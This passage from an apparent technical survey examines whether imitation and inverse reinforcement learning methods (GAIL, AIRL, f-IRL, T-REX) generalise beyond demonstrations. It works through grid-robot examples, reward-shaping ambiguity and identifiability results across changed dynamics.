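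The form of the reward determines how much of her behaviour the model has to copy. If the robot starts at (1, 1) and makes exactly eight moves, 70 of the 65,536 possible sequences end at the ball. A reward with only one adjustable number, $w$, for arriving at the ball captures the goal. With $w = 10$, the model reaches the ball on about 96% of trips and uses all 70 routes equally often. A table of separate numbers would instead capture the route she demonstrated, shifting nearly all the probability onto it. The table fits better by the method's own standard, because it gives the recorded trip a probability close to 1 instead of about 1/70.

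### GAIL and AIRL step by step

The classic algorithm is slow because it has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoided this with an idea from image generation, where one network produces images and a second network, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real ones. In their method, known as GAIL, the policy takes the place of the image generator. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, in which $D$ is the probability that they came from the learner.) Training repeats four steps:

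1. The robot acts on its current policy, which is random at first, and records its states and actions.
2. The algorithm adjusts the discriminator so that its output moves towards 1 on the demonstrator's records and towards 0 on the robot's.
3. It converts the discriminator's output into a reward for each of the robot's moves.
4. It improves the policy slightly by reinforcement learning on this reward, and returns to step 1.

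For a fixed policy $\pi$, the ideal discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the state-action distributions of the demonstrator and the learner. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and his co-authors proposed, converts this output into the reward

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log D(s,a) - \log(1 - D(s,a)),$$

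which for the ideal discriminator equals $\log\left(\rho_E / \rho_\pi\right)$.

Suppose a move makes up 0.2 of the demonstrator's behaviour and 0.05 of the robot's. The ideal discriminator outputs $0.2/(0.2+0.05) = 0.8$, and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$, or about 1.39, which encourages the robot to make the move more often. Once the robot's frequency also reaches 0.2, the discriminator outputs 0.5 and the reward is 0. The move is as useful for the task as before, so the reward measures how far the robot differs from the demonstrator rather than how useful the move is.

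Now suppose she had demonstrated a ten-move trip with a detour, although an eight-move trip earns more under the true reward. The moves that make up the shortcut are not in her recordings, so $\rho_E$ is 0 for them. Once the robot tries them, the ideal discriminator outputs 0 and the reward tends to minus infinity. Reinforcement learning on this reward therefore teaches the robot to avoid the better eight-move trip.

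AIRL also gives its discriminator a special form, to extract something more lasting than a comparison with the current policy:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Substituting this into the reward gives $\hat r = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s)$, so $f$ acts as the reward function and the second term encourages varied behaviour. At the optimum, Fu and colleagues show, $f$ equals $\log \pi_E(a\mid s)$, the log-probability of the demonstrator's own choices. On the grid, that is 0 for her move in each demonstrated cell and minus infinity for the other three moves. They report several cases in which a reward of this kind merely encourages the policy to mimic the demonstrator, even after the environment has changed. (A variant whose reward depends on the state alone does better when the dynamics change.)

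### Why the best solution is a copy

GAIL might look like a shortcut that loses some of the benefits of a proper reward. Ho and Ermon prove that inferring a reward and then training on it has the same goal. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and write a policy's expected cost as $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Maximum-entropy IRL then becomes a contest between the cost function and the policy:

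$$\max_c \min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \sum_{s,a}\left(\rho_\pi(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)\right)c(s,a),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are.

If the cost can be any function at all, the policy has only one safe option. Suppose it makes some move more often than the demonstrator does. The cost function can then raise the cost of that move without limit. If the policy makes the move less often, the cost function can lower the cost without limit. Only a policy with $\rho_\pi = \rho_E$ leaves it nothing to exploit. The costs therefore work like prices that push each frequency towards the demonstrator's, and a policy trained on the final costs reproduces her distribution exactly. (Solving the contest in the other order gives the same answer, because the problem is convex when written in terms of distributions.)

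In general, a penalty $\psi(c)$ limits which cost functions the algorithm may use, and the resulting policy minimises

$$-H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E),$$

where $\psi^*$, the convex conjugate of $\psi$, measures the mismatch between the two distributions. A constant $\psi$ demands an exact match. Ho and Ermon point out that this would be useless in practice: in a large environment, most of the recorded frequencies are exactly zero, and the policy could never visit the corresponding states and actions "simply due to lack of data". GAIL uses a different $\psi$, for which the mismatch is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

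Ghasemipour and colleagues extended this account to other methods. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero only if they are identical, and its value depends on their order. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and adds the results. The table gives the objectives, leaving out constants.

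| Method | Quantity it minimises | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E(s)}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E(a\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi(a\mid s))\right]$ | Choose her actions in the states she visited |
| DAgger | The same, averaged over states collected from successive policies | Choose her actions in the states the learner visited |
| GAIL | $\mathrm{JS}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi)$ | Visit the same states and take the same actions, with an optional bonus for randomness |
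| AIRL | $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\Vert\,\rho_E)$ | The same match, with heavy penalties for going where she did not |
| FAIRL | $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\Vert\,\rho_\pi)$ | The same match, with heavy penalties for missing places where she went |

FAIRL is their own method, and it differs from AIRL only in how it converts the discriminator's output into a reward. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, dispute the AIRL entry because its derivation assumes an ordinary discriminator, whereas the original AIRL uses the special form with $f$. An ideal discriminator of that form would make $f$ depend on the current policy, so $f$ would no longer be a fixed reward. Their objection concerns what AIRL minimises during training. In both accounts, the policy matches the demonstrator's at the global optimum.

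The methods also treat undemonstrated moves less uniformly than the shortcut example suggests. The next table gives the reward under an ideal discriminator as a function of $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$. GAIL has two columns because Ho and Ermon's cost corresponds to the reward $-\log(1-D)$, while Ghasemipour and his co-authors describe the reward as $\log D$.

| Her frequency divided by the learner's | AIRL | GAIL, $-\log(1-D)$ | GAIL, $\log D$ | FAIRL |
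|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.61 | −0.22 | −5.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 1/4 | −1.39 | 0.22 | −1.61 | 0.35 |
| Approaching 0 | Minus infinity | 0 | Minus infinity | 0 |

An undemonstrated move can thus bring an unlimited penalty or no reward. FAIRL even gives a small positive reward to moves that the learner makes somewhat too often. It pushes the learner towards a match in places the learner visits less often than the demonstrator, which Ghasemipour and his co-authors interpret as covering her distribution from the outside inwards. Although the rewards differ, every column leads to the same final policy.

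### From matching to staying close

With these results, we can state the argument for the narrow claim, that the learner stays close to the demonstrations of the target task, in three premises:

1. A learner that fully succeeds at any of these objectives reproduces the demonstrator's state-action distribution.
2. The algorithm knows that distribution only through the recordings, which contain only demonstrated behaviour.
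3. For any other behaviour, the signal is a penalty, a zero, or an accident of how the discriminator network happens to generalise.

If all three hold, nothing in the learned signal leads the robot to useful behaviour that the demonstrator did not show, except by luck.

The first premise is a theorem, but it assumes that the learner faces the same dynamics and starting states as the demonstrator, that its policy network can represent her behaviour, and that training finds the optimum. The second premise is true of the recordings, though she would presumably have driven sensibly from other cells too. The three trips contain only eight combinations of cell and move, and the discriminator is trained as if these were all of her behaviour.

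The third premise covers two situations. When the robot tries something the demonstrator never did, the discriminator gets examples of it and learns to reject it. But the discriminator has no examples of states that neither the robot nor the demonstrator has visited, so its output there is an extrapolation. For example, if someone moves the ball after training, the discriminator may reward going to either the ball or the corner where it used to be, because the training objective doesn't distinguish between them.

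The argument is weakest when the starting state changes, because the robot then can't reproduce her distribution exactly. Suppose it has the three demonstrations but always starts its own practice at (2, 4). The shortest trip goes right three times and up once. The robot can also take a ten-move detour, going down three times to (2, 1) and following the demonstrated route from there. We can compare each trip with her behaviour by counting moves as before and computing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1.39 for no overlap. The short trip scores 1.13 and the detour 0.26, so the detour does much better on GAIL's objective. Under the true reward, however, the short trip is worth 0.73 and the detour 0.39.

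Either way, the robot reaches the ball from a cell that no demonstration included, which a cloned policy is not trained to do. It learns to return to the demonstrated cells, which also explains why these methods recover from slips. If "limited to seen behaviour" means that the robot is lost outside those cells, the claim is too strong for a learner that can practise there. But the robot still returns to the demonstrator's route, even when a much better one is available.

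### What the experiments tested

The evidence that matching works well comes from tests on the demonstrated task itself. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and two older reward-based methods on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. For a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, which involved a reaching arm. GAIL needed about as much practice in the environment as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

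Ghasemipour and colleagues considered two explanations for why such methods beat cloning when demonstrations are scarce. One was that the policy has to match the states the expert visits as well as its actions. The other was that GAIL and AIRL use divergences that lead the policy to concentrate on the expert's most common behaviour, whereas cloning uses one that leads it to cover everything the expert does. They designed FAIRL to separate the two explanations. It uses the covering direction of the KL divergence, as cloning does, but also matches states.

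The demonstrations came from experts trained on four simulated bodies. Each set contained 4, 16 or 32 trajectories, with only every twentieth step kept. The table shows average returns over three training runs when each policy takes its most likely action.

| Method and number of trajectories | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL, 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
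| FAIRL, 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Cloning, 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL, 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL, 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

FAIRL beats cloning by as much as AIRL does, so the direction of the divergence can't be the main reason AIRL does better. The paper concludes that matching states is what matters and calls this result conclusive, which is probably too strong. AIRL and FAIRL also practise in the environment and cloning does not, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of matching states from the benefit of practice. DAgger did slightly better than both without an explicit term for matching states, although its expert labelled 8,000 new states after each of 200 rounds of training. Cloning's results also look unstable, since its score on Walker fell by more than half when it got eight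 times as many trajectories. Still, the gap between cloning and both AIRL and FAIRL is very large on most of the tasks, and four trajectories were enough to produce it.

None of these comparisons used a new task. The policies had the same body, dynamics and goal as the expert. Fu and colleagues found that AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well with 50 demonstrations on their benchmark, but they acknowledge that such experiments can "in a sense" be regarded as "testing on the training set".

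*Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* cites *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* for the limit on learned rewards. The cited paper supports the claim by deriving that the optimum of these methods is the expert's own distribution. It does not measure how well a learned reward carries over to a new task, so its experiments are not evidence for the limit.

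In its remaining experiments, the same algorithm produced behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. Instead of recordings, the researchers gave it target distributions over states, which they wrote as short programs. A simulated point traced a spiral and a figure of eight, and a robot arm drew a wave on an imaginary cylinder. At pushing an object to a goal, the arm did far worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the task's own reward. The method can therefore learn whatever behaviour its target distribution describes, and few-shot learning is restrictive because the target comes from a handful of demonstrations. In these experiments, however, a person had to work out the new behaviour and describe it.

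### Methods that keep the reward

One might object that methods like GAIL don't learn a reward, so we can infer little from their limits about what a real reward could do. When GAIL's training succeeds, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so a new policy trained on the finished discriminator would learn nothing. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) still describes it as fundamentally an imitation algorithm.

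Ni and colleagues designed f-IRL to produce a reward that remains usable after training. The reward $r_\theta(s)$ depends only on the state. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, estimates how often the expert and the policy visit each state, and adjusts the reward. For the KL divergence from the expert's state distribution to the learner's, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\sum_{t}\frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)},\; \sum_{t}\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\right),$$

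where $T$ is the length of a trip, $\alpha$ controls the randomness of the policy, and the covariance runs over the policy's own trips. Moving against this gradient raises the reward of trips that pass through states the policy visits too rarely.

To check that f-IRL had learned a reward, they discarded the policy and trained a new one from scratch on the learned reward alone. With one expert trajectory, the new policies earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's return on four simulated bodies. Maximum-entropy IRL did about as well, at 79% to 96%. AIRL did very badly in their experiments even before retraining. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute such failures partly to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm and to too few policy updates per discriminator update. They report effective imitation after changing both.

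This objection is right about GAIL, so results on GAIL shouldn't count as evidence about every learned reward. But most of the argument still holds. The f-IRL reward leads a new policy to match the expert's state distribution, so the first two premises apply to it almost unchanged. A reusable reward mainly helps with new dynamics, because a robot with a different body or on a slippery floor can train on it again. Ni and his co-authors also used a learned reward to help a simulated point explore a room and find a distant goal, but they specified the target distribution by hand and supplied the new task's reward, so the system did not infer a new task from demonstrations.

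### Rewards built on the right features

The eight-move example suggests a more effective way to avoid copying the demonstrated route, which is to use a reward that cannot describe routes. The reward in that example had a single number, for reaching the ball. It fit the demonstrations well, but the resulting trips were spread over 70 routes, of which the demonstrator had shown only one.

Older methods work like this. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features $f_1, \ldots, f_d$ chosen by a designer, and require the policy to match only the demonstrator's average value of each feature. For rewards with weights of limited size, Ho and Ermon show that the mismatch reduces to

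$$\left\Vert \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[f(s,a)] \right\Vert_2.$$

Any behaviour with the right feature averages is acceptable, even if it visits entirely different states from the expert. They regard this as a weakness, because the policy may fail to imitate the expert if the features are poorly chosen. In their tests on the simulated ant, two methods of this kind did worse than random actions. A learner that has to go beyond the demonstrations can benefit from this freedom, provided that the features describe the task.

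Features can also improve a discriminator. A discriminator given only the ball's position relative to the robot can recognise the demonstrator's behaviour after the ball has moved, for the same reason that a cloned policy given this input can still reproduce it. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) combines the two ideas. It begins with a phase of AIRL and aims to learn a graph-based reward that represents spatial goals, using active learning, in which the learner seeks information beyond the original demonstrations.

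Structured rewards therefore apply mainly to new starting states and new layouts, and to new objects if the features ignore irrelevant differences in appearance. The third premise no longer holds for them, because the reward signal in unvisited places is not accidental. But the knowledge that makes this possible comes from the designer or from earlier training. Including features for both the ball and its corner would bring back the ambiguity between them.

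### Learning from ranked behaviour

A learner can also stop trying to match the demonstrator. T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from demonstrations of varying quality and a ranking of them from worst to best. It fits a reward that gives higher totals to the better trips, using the probability

$$P(\tau_j \text{ is better than } \tau_i) = \frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j} r_\theta(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i} r_\theta(s) + \exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j} r_\theta(s)}.$$

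Suppose the demonstrator makes three clumsy trips from (1, 1) to the ball, of 14, 12 and 10 moves, and ranks the shortest best. A reward of −1 per move agrees with her ranking and gives a 98% probability that the 10-move trip is better than the 14-move trip. A robot trained on this reward, with trips ending at the ball, would find an eight-move route that she never showed. A method that matched her distribution of trips would still make some of the clumsy ones.

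D-REX, from the same year, doesn't need a person to do the ranking. It clones the demonstrator, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. In experiments on simulated locomotion and Atari games, policies trained with these methods often outperformed the best demonstration.

These results contradict the narrow claim more directly than any others here, because the claim's premise is that a method reproduces the demonstrator's distribution, and these methods are not designed to match it. The rankings add a direction of improvement, which the demonstrations alone lack. That direction can still be wrong, since a reward that is higher for particular cells on the best trip would fit the same ranking without producing new behaviour. The robot also gains skill only at the demonstrated task, which is not one of the six kinds of novelty. Reaching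 the red ball faster than the demonstrator is new behaviour, but the robot still has not learned to do anything with a yellow ball.

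## What demonstrations leave undecided about the reward

A learner that tries to infer the demonstrator's reward instead of copying her behaviour will find many rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, for two unrelated reasons. First, some rewards have the same best policy in the environment where she gave the demonstrations, but would have different best policies if actions had different effects. No number of demonstrations from that environment can remove this *shaping ambiguity*. Second, the demonstrations may be too similar to distinguish between two goals, such as the ball and the corner where it always lay. Demonstrating the task with the ball somewhere else would remove this *goal ambiguity*.

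### Rewards that agree until the dynamics change

A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited demonstrations would single it out, up to differences that don't matter. Adding the same constant to every reward is usually such a difference. (It does matter if a trip ends at the ball, because a large enough bonus on every move would make it worth putting off the arrival.)

Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious kind of difference in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

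$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

*Potential shaping* adds the potential of each state to the reward when the robot enters it and subtracts it when the robot leaves. Over a whole trip, these changes cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. That term is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change.

Suppose the robot stands at a junction S. Action $a$ earns a reward of 1 and leads to room X, and action $b$ earns nothing and leads to room Y. From either room, one more move, which earns nothing, ends the trip. There is no discounting, so $a$ is the right choice. Now give Y a potential of 3 and every other state a potential of 0. This adds 3 to the reward for moving into Y and subtracts 3 from the reward for moving out of it. Action $b$ still totals 0 under the shaped reward, so $a$ is still better by 1.

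A problem arises if the learner stores its reward as a table with one number for each state and action. The entry for $b$ at S is then 3, because $b$ led to Y. If someone swaps the corridors, so that $a$ leads to Y and $b$ leads to X, the entry for $b$ remains 3.

| | Total for $a$ | Total for $b$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, before or after the swap | 1 | 0 | $a$ |
| Shaped reward, before the swap | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 | $a$ |
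| Shaped reward, after the swap | 1 − 3 = −2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | $b$ |

If the potential of Y is $c$ instead of 3, then after the swap $a$ totals $1-c$ and $b$ totals $c$, so the robot chooses correctly only if $c$ is below ½. Recordings from the original layout are consistent with any value of $c$.

The amount of freedom is easy to count. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch for a demonstrator who favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Let $\lambda$ measure how random her choices are. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the state, the reward

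$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

makes $\pi$ optimal. The learner can therefore choose one number per state as it likes. On the grid, even complete knowledge of her move probabilities in all 24 cells would leave 24 of the 96 numbers in a reward table open.

This ambiguity is harmless while the robot stays in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for two common models of a slightly random demonstrator. Every reward that fits the demonstrator's policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the learner can still find the best policy, but it usually can't determine how the others rank.

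### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to consider only rewards that depend on the current state. The table then has no entry for "$b$ at S" that could absorb the bonus. Fu and colleagues build this into AIRL by splitting the function $f$ inside the discriminator into two parts,

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $g$ is the reward and $h$ acts as a potential. Training can put the shaping into $h$, and the learner afterwards throws $h$ away and keeps $g$. If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the ideal $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant. They also prove a converse: when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that produces the right policy under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state too.

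The assumption about the true reward is strong, and the junction example violates it. At the junction, the demonstrator gets her reward for taking $a$, wherever it leads. A learner that can assign reward only to states would see her go to X, conclude that X is valuable, and choose $b$ after the swap.

The proof also requires every state in the environment to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one move, or if a chain of such links joins them. The grid meets this condition because a move against the edge leaves the robot in place. An endless grid would not meet it. If its cells were coloured like a chessboard, every move would take the robot to a cell of the other colour, so no link would join a white cell to a black one. Zhang and colleagues later found a three-state environment that meets the condition but in which, they argue, AIRL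 can't recover the reward. They propose a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead. However, their derivation solves the equations only for the case where the learned and true rewards do not differ, which is close to assuming the result they want to prove, so the exact requirement seems unsettled.

Fu and his co-authors tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and then using it to train a new policy in an altered environment. In random environments with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and the new policies were optimal under the new dynamics. When the reward could also depend on the action, the new policies did only slightly better than random ones.

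Their maze test works much like the junction. A point has to reach a goal, and a wall forces it round the left side during training and round the right side in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other learned rewards encouraged the path from training, which the wall now blocked.

In one test, experimenters disabled and shrank the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after it had learned to run forwards. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, against 316 for one trained on the true reward. A policy copied over from GAIL scored −59 and didn't move forward. The original ant had run sideways, but the policy trained on the state-only reward turned the body to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs.

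No demonstration contained this crawl, so the ant is good evidence against the narrow claim. This evidence is limited because the goal was still to run forwards, the learner could practise with its altered body, and it earned only about 41% of what the true reward made possible. Restricting the reward to states can also reduce performance. On a standard imitation task with a running "half-cheetah", the state-only version earned about half as much as the unrestricted one. A state-only reward can't penalise an action directly, for instance.

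Later experiments support the same conclusion. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the maze and ant tests and adds harder mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards learned in two different mazes worked about equally well in the same third maze, as they should if they describe the goal rather than the route. Switching the RL algorithm to soft actor-critic (SAC) helped Zhang and colleagues with imitation but has a drawback for transfer. SAC gives the policy a bonus for randomness, and according to their analysis this leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the demonstrator's policy and so on the old dynamics. They therefore learn the reward with a different algorithm and use SAC only to train the new policy.

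### What one environment can guarantee

AIRL's successes depend on a restricted class of rewards. Skalse and Abate drop the restriction and let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state. The bonus at the junction would then be attached to the move into Y, whichever action made it, and would cancel even after the swap. But the reward for taking $a$ and arriving in Y could now take any value, because $a$ always leads to X before the swap and the demonstrations therefore contain no information about it.

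Suppose the learner happens to set that reward to −1,000, which fits her behaviour perfectly. Then the floor becomes slightly slippery, and $a$ leads to Y one time in a hundred. The expected reward for $a$ is now $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -9.01$, and the robot chooses $b$.

Their theorem generalises this. If the dynamics change at all, even in a single state, some of the rewards that fit the demonstrator's policy will have the wrong optimal policies. Some pairs of these rewards even rank policies in nearly opposite orders under the new dynamics. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions have no effect. The theorem covers every learner that models the demonstrator as optimal or as slightly random in the usual ways, and it holds even if the learner knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly.

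It is an impossibility result about guarantees, so it doesn't show that a learned reward will usually fail. It also allows rewards of any size. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that rewards depend only on the state and action and come from a bounded set, and then one environment does guarantee something. Let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best policy under the learned reward, $D$ the largest distance between two allowed rewards, and $\theta_{\max}$ an angle that measures how much the new dynamics $P$ differ from the old dynamics $P^0$. The loss under the new dynamics is at most

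$$\varepsilon_P = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P^0,P)\right\},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the environment and on how random the demonstrator is. A slight change in the dynamics therefore costs only a little, for the same reason that the shaped reward at the junction was harmless while $c$ stayed below ½. But even perfect data doesn't remove the term with $D$, and for a large change it can be too large to be useful.

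### Watching the same task under different dynamics

A demonstrator can reduce shaping ambiguity by performing the task in a second environment. Suppose she chooses actions at the junction by the maximum-entropy rule. Before the swap, both the true reward and the shaped one predict that she takes $a$ about 73% of the time. After the swap, the true reward still predicts 73%, but the shaped reward predicts 0.7%, so a few recordings would show which is right. With a potential of $c$, the difference between the two totals after the swap is $1-2c$, so only $c=0$ gives 73% in both layouts.

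Rolland and colleagues state exactly when two environments are enough. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the transition matrices for action $a$ in each, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ the discount factors, and $|S|$ the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

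The left-hand columns span all the shaping changes to the reward that leave the policy in the first environment the same, and the right-hand columns span those that do so in the second. When the rank is one short of the maximum, the only change that leaves both policies the same is adding a constant to the reward. This assumes that the learner knows both policies and both sets of dynamics exactly, and that the demonstrator pursues the same reward in each environment. The rank condition held in all 100 random pairs of 18-state environments. It also held on a 100-cell grid where the robot's moves went astray at two different rates, and even when the dynamics stayed the same and only the discount factor varied.

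The condition always fails if part of the state changes independently of the agent and everything else in the environment, as the wind or a stock market might. No number of demonstrators can then identify the reward, but a robot doesn't need the reward to be fully identified. On a grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues found that the reward remained unidentified, but four demonstrators under different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for any other pattern. In a model of a company's investments, where the true reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, two demonstrators were enough to identify the reward exactly.

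Perfect knowledge of two policies is unrealistic, however, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition gives little protection without it. Their example has two states, and the true reward is for being in one of them. Actions have no effect in one environment and a very slight effect in the other, which is enough to satisfy the condition. The exact negative of the true reward then explains both demonstrators almost perfectly, because neither has much influence over which state she is in. In a third environment, where actions matter, a policy trained on the negative reward does very badly.

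To tell useful pairs of environments from nearly useless ones, they measure angles. The shaping changes that an environment can't detect form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, and the recordings determine the reward only up to a move within it. With two environments, the reward must lie near where two such subspaces cross. If these are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way, as with two nearly parallel lines. The smallest angle is always zero, because constants escape detection everywhere, so the relevant one is the next smallest, $\theta_2$. If the demonstrators fall short of the best policies under the learned reward by at most $\hat\varepsilon$, the loss under any dynamics whatsoever is at most

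$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

An angle of 6° instead of 60° makes this bound about 90 times as large. The constants can also be enormous. For the usual model of a random demonstrator, one factor is the number of actions raised to the power $2 + 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 17 million for four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. The experiments were less discouraging than these worst-case bounds. On a grid with wind, transfer improved with both the angle and the amount of data. But even the smallest dataset contained 1,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator, far more than in few-shot learning.

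### Choosing where the demonstrator performs

A learner that can choose the environments for its demonstrations may need far fewer of them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a robotics lab that can easily change the friction of a surface or the mass of an object, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The paper's learner chooses the dynamics from a fixed list before each round.

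For each set of dynamics on the list, the algorithm calculates how much the best policy would change if the reward changed slightly in a given direction. If the policy wouldn't change, demonstrations under those dynamics give no information about that direction. The learner first goes through the whole list in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the dynamics that would reveal the most about what is still uncertain.

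After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the worst loss over the list is of order

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ counts the independent aspects of the reward that the listed dynamics can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related measure that also reflects how much the demonstrations vary. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound, and the length of the list affects only the warm-up. For dynamics outside the list there is an additional error that no amount of data removes, from aspects of the reward that none of the listed dynamics can reveal.

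The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the demonstrator's choices are. A wrong guess about the randomness adds an error that grows with how suboptimal the demonstrator appears. In the experiments, the features were one indicator for each combination of state and action, so assuming linearity did not restrict the reward. With richer observations, someone would have to supply good features.

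Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most in a test with 100 random mazes of 49 cells, where it needed 20 to match the performance that going through the mazes in turn reached with 100. That version skips the warm-up, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. With the warm-up, active choice needed about 60 to do so. Both versions also did well on unseen dynamics. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100. Lower is better. In the "evenly varied" lists, the dynamics all differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the "unevenly varied" lists some were near-duplicates and others differed clearly from the rest.

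| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, active choice with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Reward, each set of dynamics in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one set of dynamics only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, one set of dynamics only | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL, one set of dynamics only | 26.6 | 96.1 |

When all the demonstrations came from one environment, the cloned policy lost less under new dynamics than policies trained on the inferred reward. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the classic argument for learning rewards. The environments were small and artificial, and the score measures the worst case, but the result suggests that an inferred reward may have no advantage over a copied policy unless something removes the shaping ambiguity, such as a second environment or a restriction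 on the reward.

Surprisingly, many of the mazes the learner chose were impossible to solve. When every goal is walled off, the demonstrator wanders at random. A recording of this would be useless for cloning, but it shows that she has no preference among the open cells.

### When several goals fit

Villin and his co-authors identify the reward in states that no policy can reach as another source of ambiguity, besides shaping. On the grid, every state with the ball outside its corner is unreachable because the robot can't move the ball. The reward in those states could be anything, however many trips the demonstrator makes. Three demonstrations with the ball in a different place each time would be more useful than three thousand with the ball in the same place.

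Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, deals with this by keeping all the candidate rewards and assigning each a probability:

$$P(R\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'}P(D\mid R')\,P(R')}.$$

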